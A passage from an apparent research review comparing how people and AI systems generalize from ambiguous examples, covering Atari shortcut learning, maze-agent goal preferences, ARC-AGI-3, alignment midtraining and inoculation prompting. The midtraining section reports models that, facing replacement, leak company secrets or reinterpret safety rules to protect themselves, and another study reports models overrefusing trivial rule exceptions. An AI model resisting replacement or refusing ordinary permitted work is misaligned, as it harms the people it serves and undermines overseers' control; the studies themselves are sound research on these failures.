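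Blüml and colleagues' clearest example is Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The game moves the opponent's paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. An agent can play well by following either of these confounded cues. To separate them, the researchers froze the opponent's paddle whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. This should not affect a player who watches the ball.

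Pong's score is the player's points minus the opponent's, from −21 to 21. An agent trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, fell from 18 to −15. Four of the other five agents also went from winning to losing heavily, which suggests that they had been following the paddle. The exception, trained with IMPALA, fell only from 9 to 6. Researchers could easily have missed the problem when looking at maps of which parts of the screen influenced the agents' moves, because those maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as they would for a sensible player.

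To compare people with the agents, Blüml and colleagues ran an online study that 160 people completed. They excluded those who had stopped playing or had technical problems, which left 128. (The paper gives 134 in one passage, but 128 in both its description of the experiment and its account of the exclusions.) Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played a changed version for 15 minutes. The agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original game, or about 926 hours at normal speed.

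| Game and change | People | PPO agent | IMPALA agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent freezes as the ball approaches | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

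People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where police cars constantly chased the player in the changed version, and by about a third in Ms. Pac-Man. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the Ms. Pac-Man players were tired or had learned a safe route that didn't work in the new maze. The second explanation would mean that people had also relied on a shortcut. But the agents' scores in that game fell much further, by 95% for PPO. Even IMPALA, the agent least affected by the changes overall, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games.

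These figures exaggerate the contrast in some ways. Blüml and colleagues measured the change in each player's lead over random play, which scores about −20.6 in Pong. By that measure people improved by 55% and the PPO agent declined by 85%, but their final scores were only three points apart. People had been losing badly from the start, so their scores had little room to fall. Their low starting scores in Pong can't explain why they did so much better in Freeway and Kangaroo, though practice may explain some of that improvement, because everyone played the changed version last.

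The researchers picked the 15 changes because most agents did worse with them and the researchers expected that people would not. The gap between people and agents therefore doesn't estimate how much they would differ on a typical change. People also had 15 minutes to adjust to the change, while the agents could no longer learn. In addition, people read a description of the game's objective and, in the example the paper shows, of the change itself ("All cars are stopped").

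So the study shows that the agents had learned fragile ways of playing, but it doesn't test how people infer a goal, because the people already knew the goal. It's also unclear whether the agents were pursuing the wrong goal. In CoinRun, the agents still ran and jumped skilfully when they missed the coin, whereas an agent that loses at Pong by 15 points isn't doing anything competently. It had presumably learned a bad way of locating the ball. Kangaroo is harder to classify. The player earns points for punching monkeys and for reaching a baby kangaroo, and Blüml and colleagues report that agents prioritised fighting over reaching the baby. With no monkeys left, the agents scored nothing. They may not have learned to seek the baby, or they may have failed because the screen was unfamiliar.

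### What people know before they start

One reason people coped with the changes is that they could still recognise everything on the screen. A red ball is still a ball, and a parked car is less dangerous than a moving one. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested how much people depend on such knowledge by hiding different kinds of familiar visual information in a game. People needed about 2 minutes to solve the original game, but more than 20 minutes for some of the altered versions.

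People relied heavily on general expectations, such as that a scene contains distinct objects and that things that look the same behave the same way. When the game violated these expectations, people lost much of the speed that makes them look like exceptional learners. Their advantage in ordinary games therefore comes largely from prior knowledge, which the games' designers share and use when they draw the screens.

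In HackAtari, "simpler" means simpler for someone with human expectations. A road full of stationary cars is unfamiliar to a network that has only seen moving ones, so stopping the cars doesn't necessarily make the game easier for it.

If knowing about objects explains people's success, giving that knowledge to an agent should help. Blüml and colleagues tried this in several ways. One agent, also trained with PPO, saw only the objects, with the background masked out. It scored 18 in ordinary Pong and 12 when the opponent froze, so it kept most of its skill. But in Freeway it scored 33 with moving cars and 0 with stationary ones. Agents of this kind generally coped well with new colours but still did badly when the game worked differently. People also know what objects do, which these agents had to learn from a single game.

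### Agents with stable preferences

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that agents behave less randomly in unfamiliar settings than the Atari results might suggest. They trained 108 agents to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one object throughout, and others trained on one object and then a second. They then placed each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first. The agents ran through each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects 100 times.

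Colour and shape always go together when the only goal is a red cross, so these mazes work as cue-conflict tests. An agent might go for a red ring over a black cross, or the reverse. Brown and Young asked whether each agent's choices were consistent enough for a single score per object to predict them. If *s* is an object's score, then the probability that the agent chooses A over B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

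Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Training had not rewarded the agents for being consistent about pairs of objects.

Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, and being a cross mattered most. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted through the second. If both stages shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and the new one less than they would have otherwise.

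Brown and Young explain these effects with a model partly inspired by Rescorla and Wagner's formula, in which a familiar cue blocks learning about a new one. In a simplified version, each feature has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the value of the goal object to a fixed target, and its features share the increase equally. Suppose the target is 4 and every feature starts at 0.

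| Training | "red" | "black" | "cross" |
|---|---|---|---|
| red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 |

After the first stage, a black cross is already worth 2 because it is a cross. Its value has to rise by only 2 more, so "black" and "cross" each gain 1. "Red" keeps its value of 2 because no red object appears in the second stage. If the agent then chooses between a red ring, worth 2, and a black ring, worth 1, it picks the red one about 73% of the time, even though its most recent goal was black.

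In the full model, some features can gain value faster than others, which represents the greater influence of shape. Training on one feature can also change the value of another. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that left out the order of the stages predicted them almost as well, so the order had a real but fairly small effect.

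The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people with the same experience would make similar choices. The preference for shape could have a different cause from children's choices when they extend the word "dax", even if the outcome looks the same. The preference also varies among maze agents. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, and it usually chose a yellow gem over a red line, so it seemed to go by colour.

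Ramanauskas and Şimşek investigated that result in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) by training more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. An agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent can find a yellow line using either. An agent that relies on the green grid barely detects a red line but still detects a yellow gem. People looking at the same screen would say it prefers yellow, but it may not distinguish yellow from green at all.

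Which grid an agent relied on was largely arbitrary. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek repeated the training with a different random seed, which changes the network's starting values and the mazes it sees, the agent's preference could change too. Many agents chose a green line over a yellow gem, while others trained in the same way chose the gem. Of another 512 agents, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and still navigated competently. Brown and Young trained each of their agents with only one seed. They trained many agents, which makes the general patterns more believable, but any one agent's preferences could be partly due to chance.

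### Two features in one sentence

Unlike maze agents, language models learn from a great deal of human writing, so they might share more of people's expectations. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) compared people and language models using a test called AmbiBench. Each sentence in the test had two features that could determine its label. For example, "The hawk is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor place.

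In the first experiment, people and models saw two labelled sentences, and more than one feature could explain the labels. Suppose the sentence about the hawk is labelled X, and "The director is in the museum" is labelled Y. The next sentence is "The hiker is in the meadow". A learner who goes by place will answer X, while one who goes by whether the subject is a person or an animal will answer Y. Some instructions named the feature that mattered, and others replaced its name with "category withheld".

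When the instructions named the feature, people answered perfectly on five of the six features. The best models of the time, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close. Other models did poorly, including some of similar size that were not trained on human feedback. When the instructions did not name the feature, people and many of the models got about 50% right, the same as guessing.

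The one exception was when the feature that mattered was negation, as in "is not in the museum", which people got right 100% of the time without any help. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that "not" stands out to people in a way it doesn't to models. The perfect score reflects a preference for negation rather than an ability to work out the answer. The competing feature in those sentences was whether they named a particular person, and somebody who always goes by negation would be wrong every time that was the right feature. The preference needs confirming in a larger group, because only 51 people took this version of the test, about eight or nine for each of the six features.

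In the second experiment, the two features varied independently over 20 sentences, and 96 people learned the correct answer after each guess. The best model did significantly better than people, but neither matched an ideal learner who already knows which two features to consider. After the first sentence, each new one has a 1 in 2 chance of revealing which feature matters, so after five sentences this learner has a 1 in 16 chance of still being unsure. People had to discover the possible features, and some may have got tired or distracted. Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling the model's result superhuman, since the participants were a single sample of paid online workers.

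The researchers also tested why some models did much better than others. They gave an older model extra training on 272 sets of sentences from four of the tasks, with two features varying in each set. It then did about as well as the best model on the two tasks left out of its training. Training on similar sentences in which only one feature varied made no difference, so the model seems to have learned something general about resolving ambiguity from the ambiguous examples. After 20 examples, even the best models could do the tasks well but often failed to name the feature they should have been using.

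These models are now four years old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Newer comparisons with people tend to study other abilities. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) examined how people and models choose their own goals. Players decide which of six potions to make and then try to find its recipe. The 175 people explored the potions gradually and varied a good deal in how they played. Most of the five models either kept making a potion whose recipe they had already found or performed surprisingly badly, and each model played much the same way from run to run. Telling models to reason step by step or to act like the student participants helped only a little. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. Because players chose their own goals,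 the task also doesn't show how well a model would infer what somebody else wants.

### Games that don't state their goal

ARC-AGI-3, the third in a series of tests created by the researcher François Chollet, comes closer to that question. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of inputs and outputs and has to infer the rule that connects them. The third consists of games with no instructions or stated objective (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Players have to work out what their actions do and what counts as winning as they play.

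People can infer an intended goal fairly easily. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), more than 1,200 people played over 3,900 games in a preview of a test and completed most of them. The best AI system in the preview scored 12.58%. When the full test came out in March 2026, the leading general-purpose models scored under 1%.

Their scores then rose quickly. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official setup, which, according to The Decoder, discarded the model's reasoning after each action. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup. It also became the first model to score 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), but this was on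 the adapted setup (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it saves, while the adapted setup preserves its reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long histories. The standard setup is useful for comparing models from different companies on equal terms. The adapted one seems fairer for comparing models with people, because people still remember why they pressed a button after pressing it.

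The best models also no longer need more attempts than people. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Earlier models may have struggled partly with seeing the games rather than understanding them. *DiG-bench* (2026) tested text versions of five ARC-AGI-3 games, with the logic kept as similar as possible. On these, an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people. The medians were nearly identical, at 24 for the model and 23 for people, so a minority of slow attempts probably explains much of the difference in the averages.

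People and models may still reach the answer in different ways. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) compares what people said aloud while playing ARC-AGI-3 with the records of language-model agents. Both often tested hypotheses and drew on familiar analogies, but people more often explored without a definite hypothesis. People also described the game in qualitative terms in 50% of 144 successful runs, while agents did so in 14.3% of 119. These differences could matter when the evidence doesn't settle the answer, but they can't be seen in the final scores.

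### Finding a goal with feedback and without it

A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a system can discover an unstated goal by experimenting, which is different from choosing between goals that fit the same examples without further evidence. If the woman with the toy reacts whenever someone tries a box, a learner can tell "red", "left" and "red and left" apart in at most two attempts, whatever they believed at the start.

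If she doesn't react, the learner has only prior beliefs and assumptions about her choice of box, and a clever learner without the right assumptions can do no better than a simple one. The two experiments in AmbiBench differ in the same way. In one, the features were confounded and there was no feedback, so guessing was about as good as any other strategy. In the other, an answer followed each guess, so a good learner could soon identify the intended feature.

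ARC-AGI-3 gives feedback of this kind because a level ends when the player meets its winning condition. A player who has the wrong idea of the goal wastes some actions and can then try something else. The CoinRun and HackAtari agents couldn't revise their goals this way because they had stopped learning before the test began. Their results show which cue they had come to rely on. An ARC-AGI-3 score measures how efficiently a player can replace a wrong guess, and a system could be excellent at that and still make a first guess that few people would make.

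The first guess matters most when nobody is likely to notice a mistake. Tamkin and colleagues illustrate this with a model that writes commands to create online storage. They gave it two examples, which happened to involve people with Japanese names and a data centre in Japan, and then asked for storage for somebody with a different kind of name. The model sometimes switched to another data centre, and did so far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. One more example nearly always corrected it, but the user would first have to notice the wrong location, which could be a few characters in a long command.

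## Does giving a machine the reasons behind examples change what it learns?

The user in that example might have avoided the problem by telling the model why the first two examples used a data centre in Japan. Developers often train language models on thousands of examples of good behaviour, which show what to do but not why. Several teams have now tried supplying the reasons too.

### The same cheeses for two reasons

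A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, a stage called *pretraining*. Developers later *fine-tune* it on examples of the answers they want. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between the two. They generated many texts discussing a model spec, a document that sets out how a model should behave, and trained the model on them. The texts included memos, research reports, blog posts and case studies, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*.

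In the simplest experiment, Li and colleagues trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model that had only been pretrained, on identical chats that expressed cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they like affordable things, because they like American things, or just because they like certain cheeses. Before this training, one copy was trained on texts that attributed the preferences to affordability, and the other on texts that attributed them to pro-American values.

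After the cheese chats, the researchers asked the copies about other subjects. The copy with the affordability texts consistently preferred cheaper items in areas like art, transport and fashion. The copy with the pro-American texts endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The pattern held on average over four training runs with different random seeds.

To test whether the texts alone had taught these values, Li and colleagues trained other copies on the texts and then on general instructions, leaving out the chats about cheese. These copies showed the values less strongly. The Decoder adds that the texts had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, not just mention the two together.

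Bayes' rule can show why texts and examples might work better together. Suppose that after the texts, a learner gives "affordable" a probability of 0.30, "American" 0.05, "only cheese" 0.05 and "no such preference" 0.60. The cheese chats would be certain if any of the first three were right, and would have a probability of 0.1 if the last were. After the chats, "affordable" rises to 0.65 and "American" to 0.11. The chats multiply both probabilities by the same factor, so "affordable" remains six times as likely as "American". These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that the network does anything like this calculation.

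### When a few examples disagree

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment of the same kind in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. Their models assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world. Some models first trained on texts about dispatchers who follow a charter whose rules for sharing out work never mention cost, and others on texts about dispatchers who maximize profit. All the models then trained on 8,192 assignments in which following the charter and maximizing profit meant choosing the same crew.

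The researchers then tested the models on assignments where the two goals conflicted. GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, made the charter's choice 90% of the time with the charter texts and the profitable choice 92% of the time with the profit texts. So the texts had a large effect when the examples fitted both goals.

Baines and colleagues next replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with ones that contradicted the texts. The model with the charter texts now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the model with the profit texts chose profit 46% of the time.

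Baines and colleagues describe this as brittleness, but the new examples also changed which goal fitted the evidence. Profit now fitted all 8,192 assignments, and the charter fitted all but 164. A Bayesian learner who expected no mistakes in the examples would also have abandoned the charter. The CoinRun agents were similarly sensitive to a change in 2% of their training levels. Real training data contain errors, though. A person who had heard good reasons for the charter might have dismissed a few odd assignments as mistakes, but in the model they overrode 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) of midtraining.

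The change didn't appear in the model's answers about itself, which still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. Similarly, when Google DeepMind researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on texts about good traits, early versions could list the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. These models had learned which goal their developers intended without adopting it, so asking a model about its values is a poor test of whether the reasons changed its behavior.

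### Reasons or just more detail?

Li and colleagues also tried their method on a more serious problem. In their test, a model handling a company's email discovers that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking company secrets. The model was fine-tuned on short conversations that included no situations like this. The spec explained, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and it drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

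| How often the model did something harmful | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| before this training | 68% | 54% |
| examples that include written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| texts about the spec, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Combining the texts and the examples worked better than using either alone, but the advantage shrank with more data. After training on up to 80,000 examples with written reasoning, Qwen3-32B rarely did anything harmful even without the texts. The rates of harmful behavior with and without the texts were then too close to zero for the test to distinguish the two approaches.

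The texts contained more than reasons, so this result doesn't show that the reasons mattered. Li and colleagues tested this more directly in a further comparison, for which they wrote three specs with the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and a third broke them into many smaller rules and was as long as the second. The amount of training was the same for all three.

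Both longer specs reduced harmful behaviour more than the bare rules did. Explanations had a clearer advantage in preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify harm. For example, it might argue that its own deletion is an irreversible action that a rule is meant to prevent. With Qwen2.5-32B, this happened 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with the smaller rules and 2% with the explanations. With Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. The reasons helped, but much of the overall benefit could also come from spelling out the rules in more detail.

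Some of the benefit of giving a model reasons may come from examples in the texts that explain them. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples, so that a model could learn about them only from the texts. The texts raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with those clauses from 19% to 53%, and that of a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, from 26% to 37%. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced the texts' worked examples of those clauses with the same amount of description, which suggests that reasons alone were not enough to produce the full gains.

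It is also unclear how well the effect lasts. The Decoder notes that Li and colleagues did not test it under reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues did, using another model, and found that the charter texts made a difference of 34% after ordinary fine-tuning on the ambiguous assignments, but only 8% after reinforcement learning in which the model answered without reasoning first. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a model about the size of o4-mini was trained on stories and articles about AI systems behaving well or badly. The effects mostly faded after reasoning training and did not carry over to realistic tasks. Those texts were not about a spec, so the result is only indirect evidence about Li and colleagues' method. However, Baines and colleagues report that in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, improvements from texts about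 a model's constitution could survive later reinforcement learning.

### A reason with every answer

Developers can also attach a reason to each example. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) did this in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, using decisions about when to break a rule. They asked 303 people about ten situations, each with six degrees of violation. In one, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and has said not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest flour costs $10.01. Of the people who saw that price, 92.3% would buy the flour, while language models nearly always refused.

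The researchers then fine-tuned two models on people's answers, using either the "yes" or "no" alone or the answer with the person's explanation. The table shows the average gap between the models' refusal rates and people's, in percentage points.

| Fine-tuning | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| none | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| yes or no only | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| yes or no, with explanation | 15.9 | 21.9 |

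DiSorbo and colleagues emphasise the GPT-4o result, which is striking because the model trained on only 50 explained answers for each situation, compared with 303 plain ones. But OpenAI's system rejected many of the training sets, so the two versions covered only five and four situations respectively. The Gemini comparison was cleaner, with all ten situations and 303 answers of each kind. There, the explanations did not help, and the version trained on plain answers came slightly closer to people's judgments.

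Each training answer began with "yes" or "no" and gave the explanation afterwards. The explanations must therefore have changed how GPT-4o responded to the situation, since the benefit can't have come from the model writing out its reasons before deciding.

Models trained with explanations for one situation also came closer to people's judgments in the others. The average gap was 23.6 points for GPT-4o and 15.8 for Gemini. The models' refusals matched people's at particular degrees of violation, so they had not simply become more lenient. DiSorbo and colleagues give these figures only for training with explanations, so it is hard to tell whether training on plain answers would have carried over as well.

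### Explaining a trait away

A reason can also stop a model from learning something. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, half in Spanish and half in French. Asked other kinds of questions in English, the model replied in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. They repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before the Spanish examples only. When they removed the instruction at test time, the model never replied in Spanish.

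The technique, *inoculation prompting*, also works when two traits always appear together in the training data. Another experiment used the same training answers with two different instructions. Every answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When an instruction to reply in Spanish preceded every example, the model learned to reply in English, still often in capitals. When the instruction was to use capitals, it learned to reply in Spanish without them.

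Tan and colleagues think an instruction works by making the trait less surprising. A model told to speak Spanish is already likely to use Spanish, so the examples do little to change its general habits. Blocking in animals works similarly. The content of the instruction matters. When the examples contained insecure computer code, describing the hidden flaws kept the model from becoming malicious in other areas, but a similar instruction that didn't mention the flaws did not. However, the model may just learn to show the trait when a prompt calls for it, and Tan and colleagues found that other instructions could bring back a suppressed trait fairly easily.

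O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, combined this technique with midtraining. Their texts said that AI systems may behave badly in a context identified by an invented marker but behave well elsewhere. They then fine-tuned a 120-billion-parameter model on dangerous advice that carried the marker. When the marker was absent, the model gave bad advice of the same kind at a rate of 0.21, compared with 0.49 for a model not trained on the texts. On broader tests of bad behaviour, the rates were 0.17 and 0.41. Using the marker without the texts did not help, so the model must have learned the marker's meaning from the texts. But plain inoculation prompting worked at least as well, and the results did not replicate reliably in a smaller and a larger model.

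### Is this like explaining something to a person?

In all these experiments, information from outside the examples helped determine what the model learned from them. People use such information too. An instruction to speak Spanish explains Spanish answers much as full hands explain why someone presses a lamp with their head. Reasons can also mislead both people and models. Adults who look for an explanation can overlook exceptions to it, and Li and colleagues' method taught pro-American values from the cheese chats as readily as it taught affordability.

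This doesn't show that people and models learn from explanations in the same way. A person can use a one-sentence explanation immediately, while Li and colleagues' main safety experiments used 41 million tokens of text to change a network's weights. The texts may just strengthen a link between the model's own behaviour and a value, which later examples then bring out. A person who takes examples as teaching can also ask why the teacher chose them and not others.

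One experiment could separate these possibilities by changing only what the texts say about how the examples were chosen. Two copies of a model would train on the same chats, in which every preferred cheese is both cheap and American. One copy's texts would say that a teacher chose the examples from a full range of cheeses to convey a preference. The other's would say that the examples came from a shop that stocked only cheap American cheeses and expensive imported ones. Both sets of texts would mention price and country equally often, without giving either as the reason.

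The test would offer a choice between a cheap and an expensive imported product. A teacher who wanted to convey affordability would probably have included a cheap imported cheese, so a learner who reasons about the teacher should be less inclined to choose by price. The shop had no such cheese, so its absence is not evidence about the preference. If the two copies learn only to link cheese with price and country from the texts, they should choose alike. If the copy with the teacher is less drawn to the cheap product, it is using information about how the examples were chosen, as the theory of pedagogical sampling predicts for people. People would have to take the same test, because the observers in Ho and colleagues' experiments made little use of such information.

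## How could human-style generalization be measured?

*Human-style generalization* means extending ambiguous examples to new cases as people do. To measure it, researchers need to give people and models the same test and have a way to compare their answers. A model could be right as often as people are and still generalize differently, so the measure has to capture the pattern of choices. Most attempts so far have used categories of objects, which are simpler than goals.

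### Daxes, feps and a green circle

*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) adapts a method from psychology to test how machine learners use two features. The learner sees coloured shapes labelled "dax" or "fep" and then labels a green circle. Colour determines the label and shape is irrelevant, but the examples don't always show this.

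| Condition | Labelled "dax" | Labelled "fep" |
|---|---|---|
| cue conflict | green diamond | purple circle |
| zero shot | green diamond | purple diamond |
| partial exposure | green diamond | purple diamond, purple circle |

In the cue-conflict condition, colour and shape are confounded, so a learner who goes by colour calls the green circle a dax, while one who goes by shape calls it a fep. In the zero-shot condition, every example is a diamond, so only colour can explain the labels, and the learner has never seen a circle. The partial-exposure condition adds a purple circle. Colour is still the only single feature that explains every label, so a learner who wants the simplest rule should still answer "dax". But a learner who judges by overall similarity will have reason to choose either label, because the green circle has the colour of the dax and the shape of one of the feps.

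Two scores come out of this. Write *A* for the proportion of test items that the learner labels by colour after training in a given condition. Then

$$\text{feature-level bias} = A_{\text{cue conflict}} - 0.5$$

$$\text{exemplar-versus-rule score} = A_{\text{zero shot}} - A_{\text{partial exposure}}$$

Suppose a network classifies 30% of the test items by colour after cue conflict, 95% after zero shot and 70% after partial exposure. Its feature-level bias is 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20, so it is biased towards shape. Its exemplar-versus-rule score is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25, so seeing the purple circle made it classify by colour less often, although the circle was no evidence against colour.

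A high exemplar-versus-rule score doesn't prove that a learner compares new items with remembered ones. A learner might give equal probability to three rules: colour decides, only green diamonds are daxes, or only purple diamonds are feps. All three fit the zero-shot examples, and two of them make the green circle a dax, so the learner answers "dax" with probability 0.67. The purple fep circle then rules out "only purple diamonds are feps", and the probability falls to 0.50. This learner uses only rules but still scores 0.17. Dasgupta and colleagues call a learner exemplar-based if it relies on many features at once, and that is the best way to interpret the score.

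The networks tested are now mainly of historical interest. One small network learned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, with the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. It classified 19.7% of the test reviews correctly after cue conflict, 84% after zero shot and 30.1% after partial exposure, so it relied much more on the word than on the sentiment and had an exemplar-versus-rule score of 0.54. In a test with photographs of faces, a network that had to recognise men classified blond men more accurately when its training data included no blond women (75% correct, compared with 60%), so more varied training data made it worse.

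Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, found that how a model generalizes depends on how it receives the examples. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on artificial data. The transformers followed the simple rule perfectly when they had learned the examples in training, but generalized by overall similarity when the examples appeared in the prompt. A language model with 70 billion parameters was partly rule-based even with examples in the prompt, while one with 1 billion was not. A score therefore applies to one model used in one way, and is weak evidence about neural networks in general.

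Dasgupta and colleagues did not test any people. Based on earlier research, they expected people to go by shape after cue conflict and by colour after partial exposure. For the shape preference, they cite Landau, Smith and Jones's experiment with the wooden dax, which compared shape with size and texture but not with colour. Chan and colleagues reused the partial-exposure test with models only.

*Centaur* (2024) includes a text version of two related experiments in which 228 people made 37,848 choices about objects that differed in shape, size and shading. But those objects followed a different design, so to get the missing human scores, someone would have to run the three conditions with people, on the same items as the models.

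### Making the same mistakes

Even with human scores, a comparison of averages could mislead. Two students can each get 80 of 100 questions right and fail on completely different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore proposed *error consistency*, which measures whether two learners go wrong on the same items. It uses a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

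Two learners agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the items by chance. If they agree on 0.84 of them, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A kappa of 0 means they agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 means they agree on every item.

Geirhos and colleagues used pictures in which one object had the surface texture of another. Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. Several image-recognition networks chose among the same categories for the same pictures.

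| Pair | Average kappa |
|---|---|
| two people | 0.331 |
| a person and AlexNet (2012) | 0.080 |
| a person and ResNet-50 | 0.068 |
| a person and CORnet-S | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |

CORnet-S had a brain-inspired structure, and its designers had called it the best current model of part of the primate visual system. Its errors were far more like those of ResNet-50, an ordinary network, than like people's. Geirhos and colleagues add that even a high kappa wouldn't prove that two learners use the same strategy, since different strategies can produce the same answers.

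Kappa estimates are also noisy. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) calculated that even with 400 test items, the 95% confidence interval spans about 0.2, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in an influential benchmark. They conclude that this gap is probably real, but that many reported differences between vision models are not statistically significant.

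Differences in accuracy also limit how high kappa can be. If people get half the items right and a model gets 90% right, the two can agree on at most 60% of items. Chance alone would give 50% agreement, so kappa can't exceed 0.2, however similar their reasoning. Klein and colleagues recommend choosing items that people get right about half the time. Kappa then equals the share of answers the model would have to copy from people, while answering the rest independently, to produce the observed agreement.

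Ambiguous items have no right answer, so nobody can make an error on them. But kappa can also compare the choices themselves, for example whether two learners both chose by colour. Following the advice of Klein and colleagues then means using items on which people split about evenly.

### Matching the majority

When people disagree, a model can match the most common answer without matching people. Suppose 80% of people go by colour on every item in a test. One model always goes by colour, and another does so on a random 80% of items.

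| Model | Gives the majority's answer | Agrees with a randomly chosen person | Kappa | Gap from people's 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always goes by colour | 100% | 80% | 0 | 20 points |
| goes by colour 80% of the time | 80% | 68% | 0 | 0 points |

The model that always chooses by colour scores higher on both measures of agreement, although it never makes the choice that a fifth of people make. Kappa doesn't distinguish the two models, because neither model's choices track those of any particular person. Only the last column shows which model reproduces the spread of human answers. If a test's items divided people to different degrees, researchers could compare the proportions item by item, and a model would do well only if its answers were most divided on the items where people's answers are.

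The figure of 80% could mean that four in five people always go by colour, or that each person does so 80% of the time. Researchers would need several answers from each person and each model to find out which.

### Passing guesses down a chain

Unlike the measures above, which compare choices, *iterated learning* is meant to recover the priors behind them. One learner sees some examples and guesses the rule. The experimenter draws new examples from that guess and shows them to the next learner, and the process repeats. If all learners have the same prior, update it by Bayes' rule and pick each candidate rule with a probability equal to its posterior probability, the distribution of guesses eventually matches the prior, whatever examples came first.

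The toy case shows why. Suppose the prior is 0.45 for "red", 0.45 for "left" and 0.10 for "red and left", and each learner sees one placement drawn at random from the previous learner's rule. The chain starts with "red and left", so the first learner sees the red box on the left. Under strong sampling, the probability of "red and left" is then 0.18. If the first learner guesses "red" instead, the next one may see a red box on the right, which rules out "red and left". Over many chains, the share of learners who guess "red and left" is 0.18 in the first round, 0.11 in the second and 0.10 in the third, which is the prior. Each guess loses some of the information in the starting example, so later guesses depend more on the prior.

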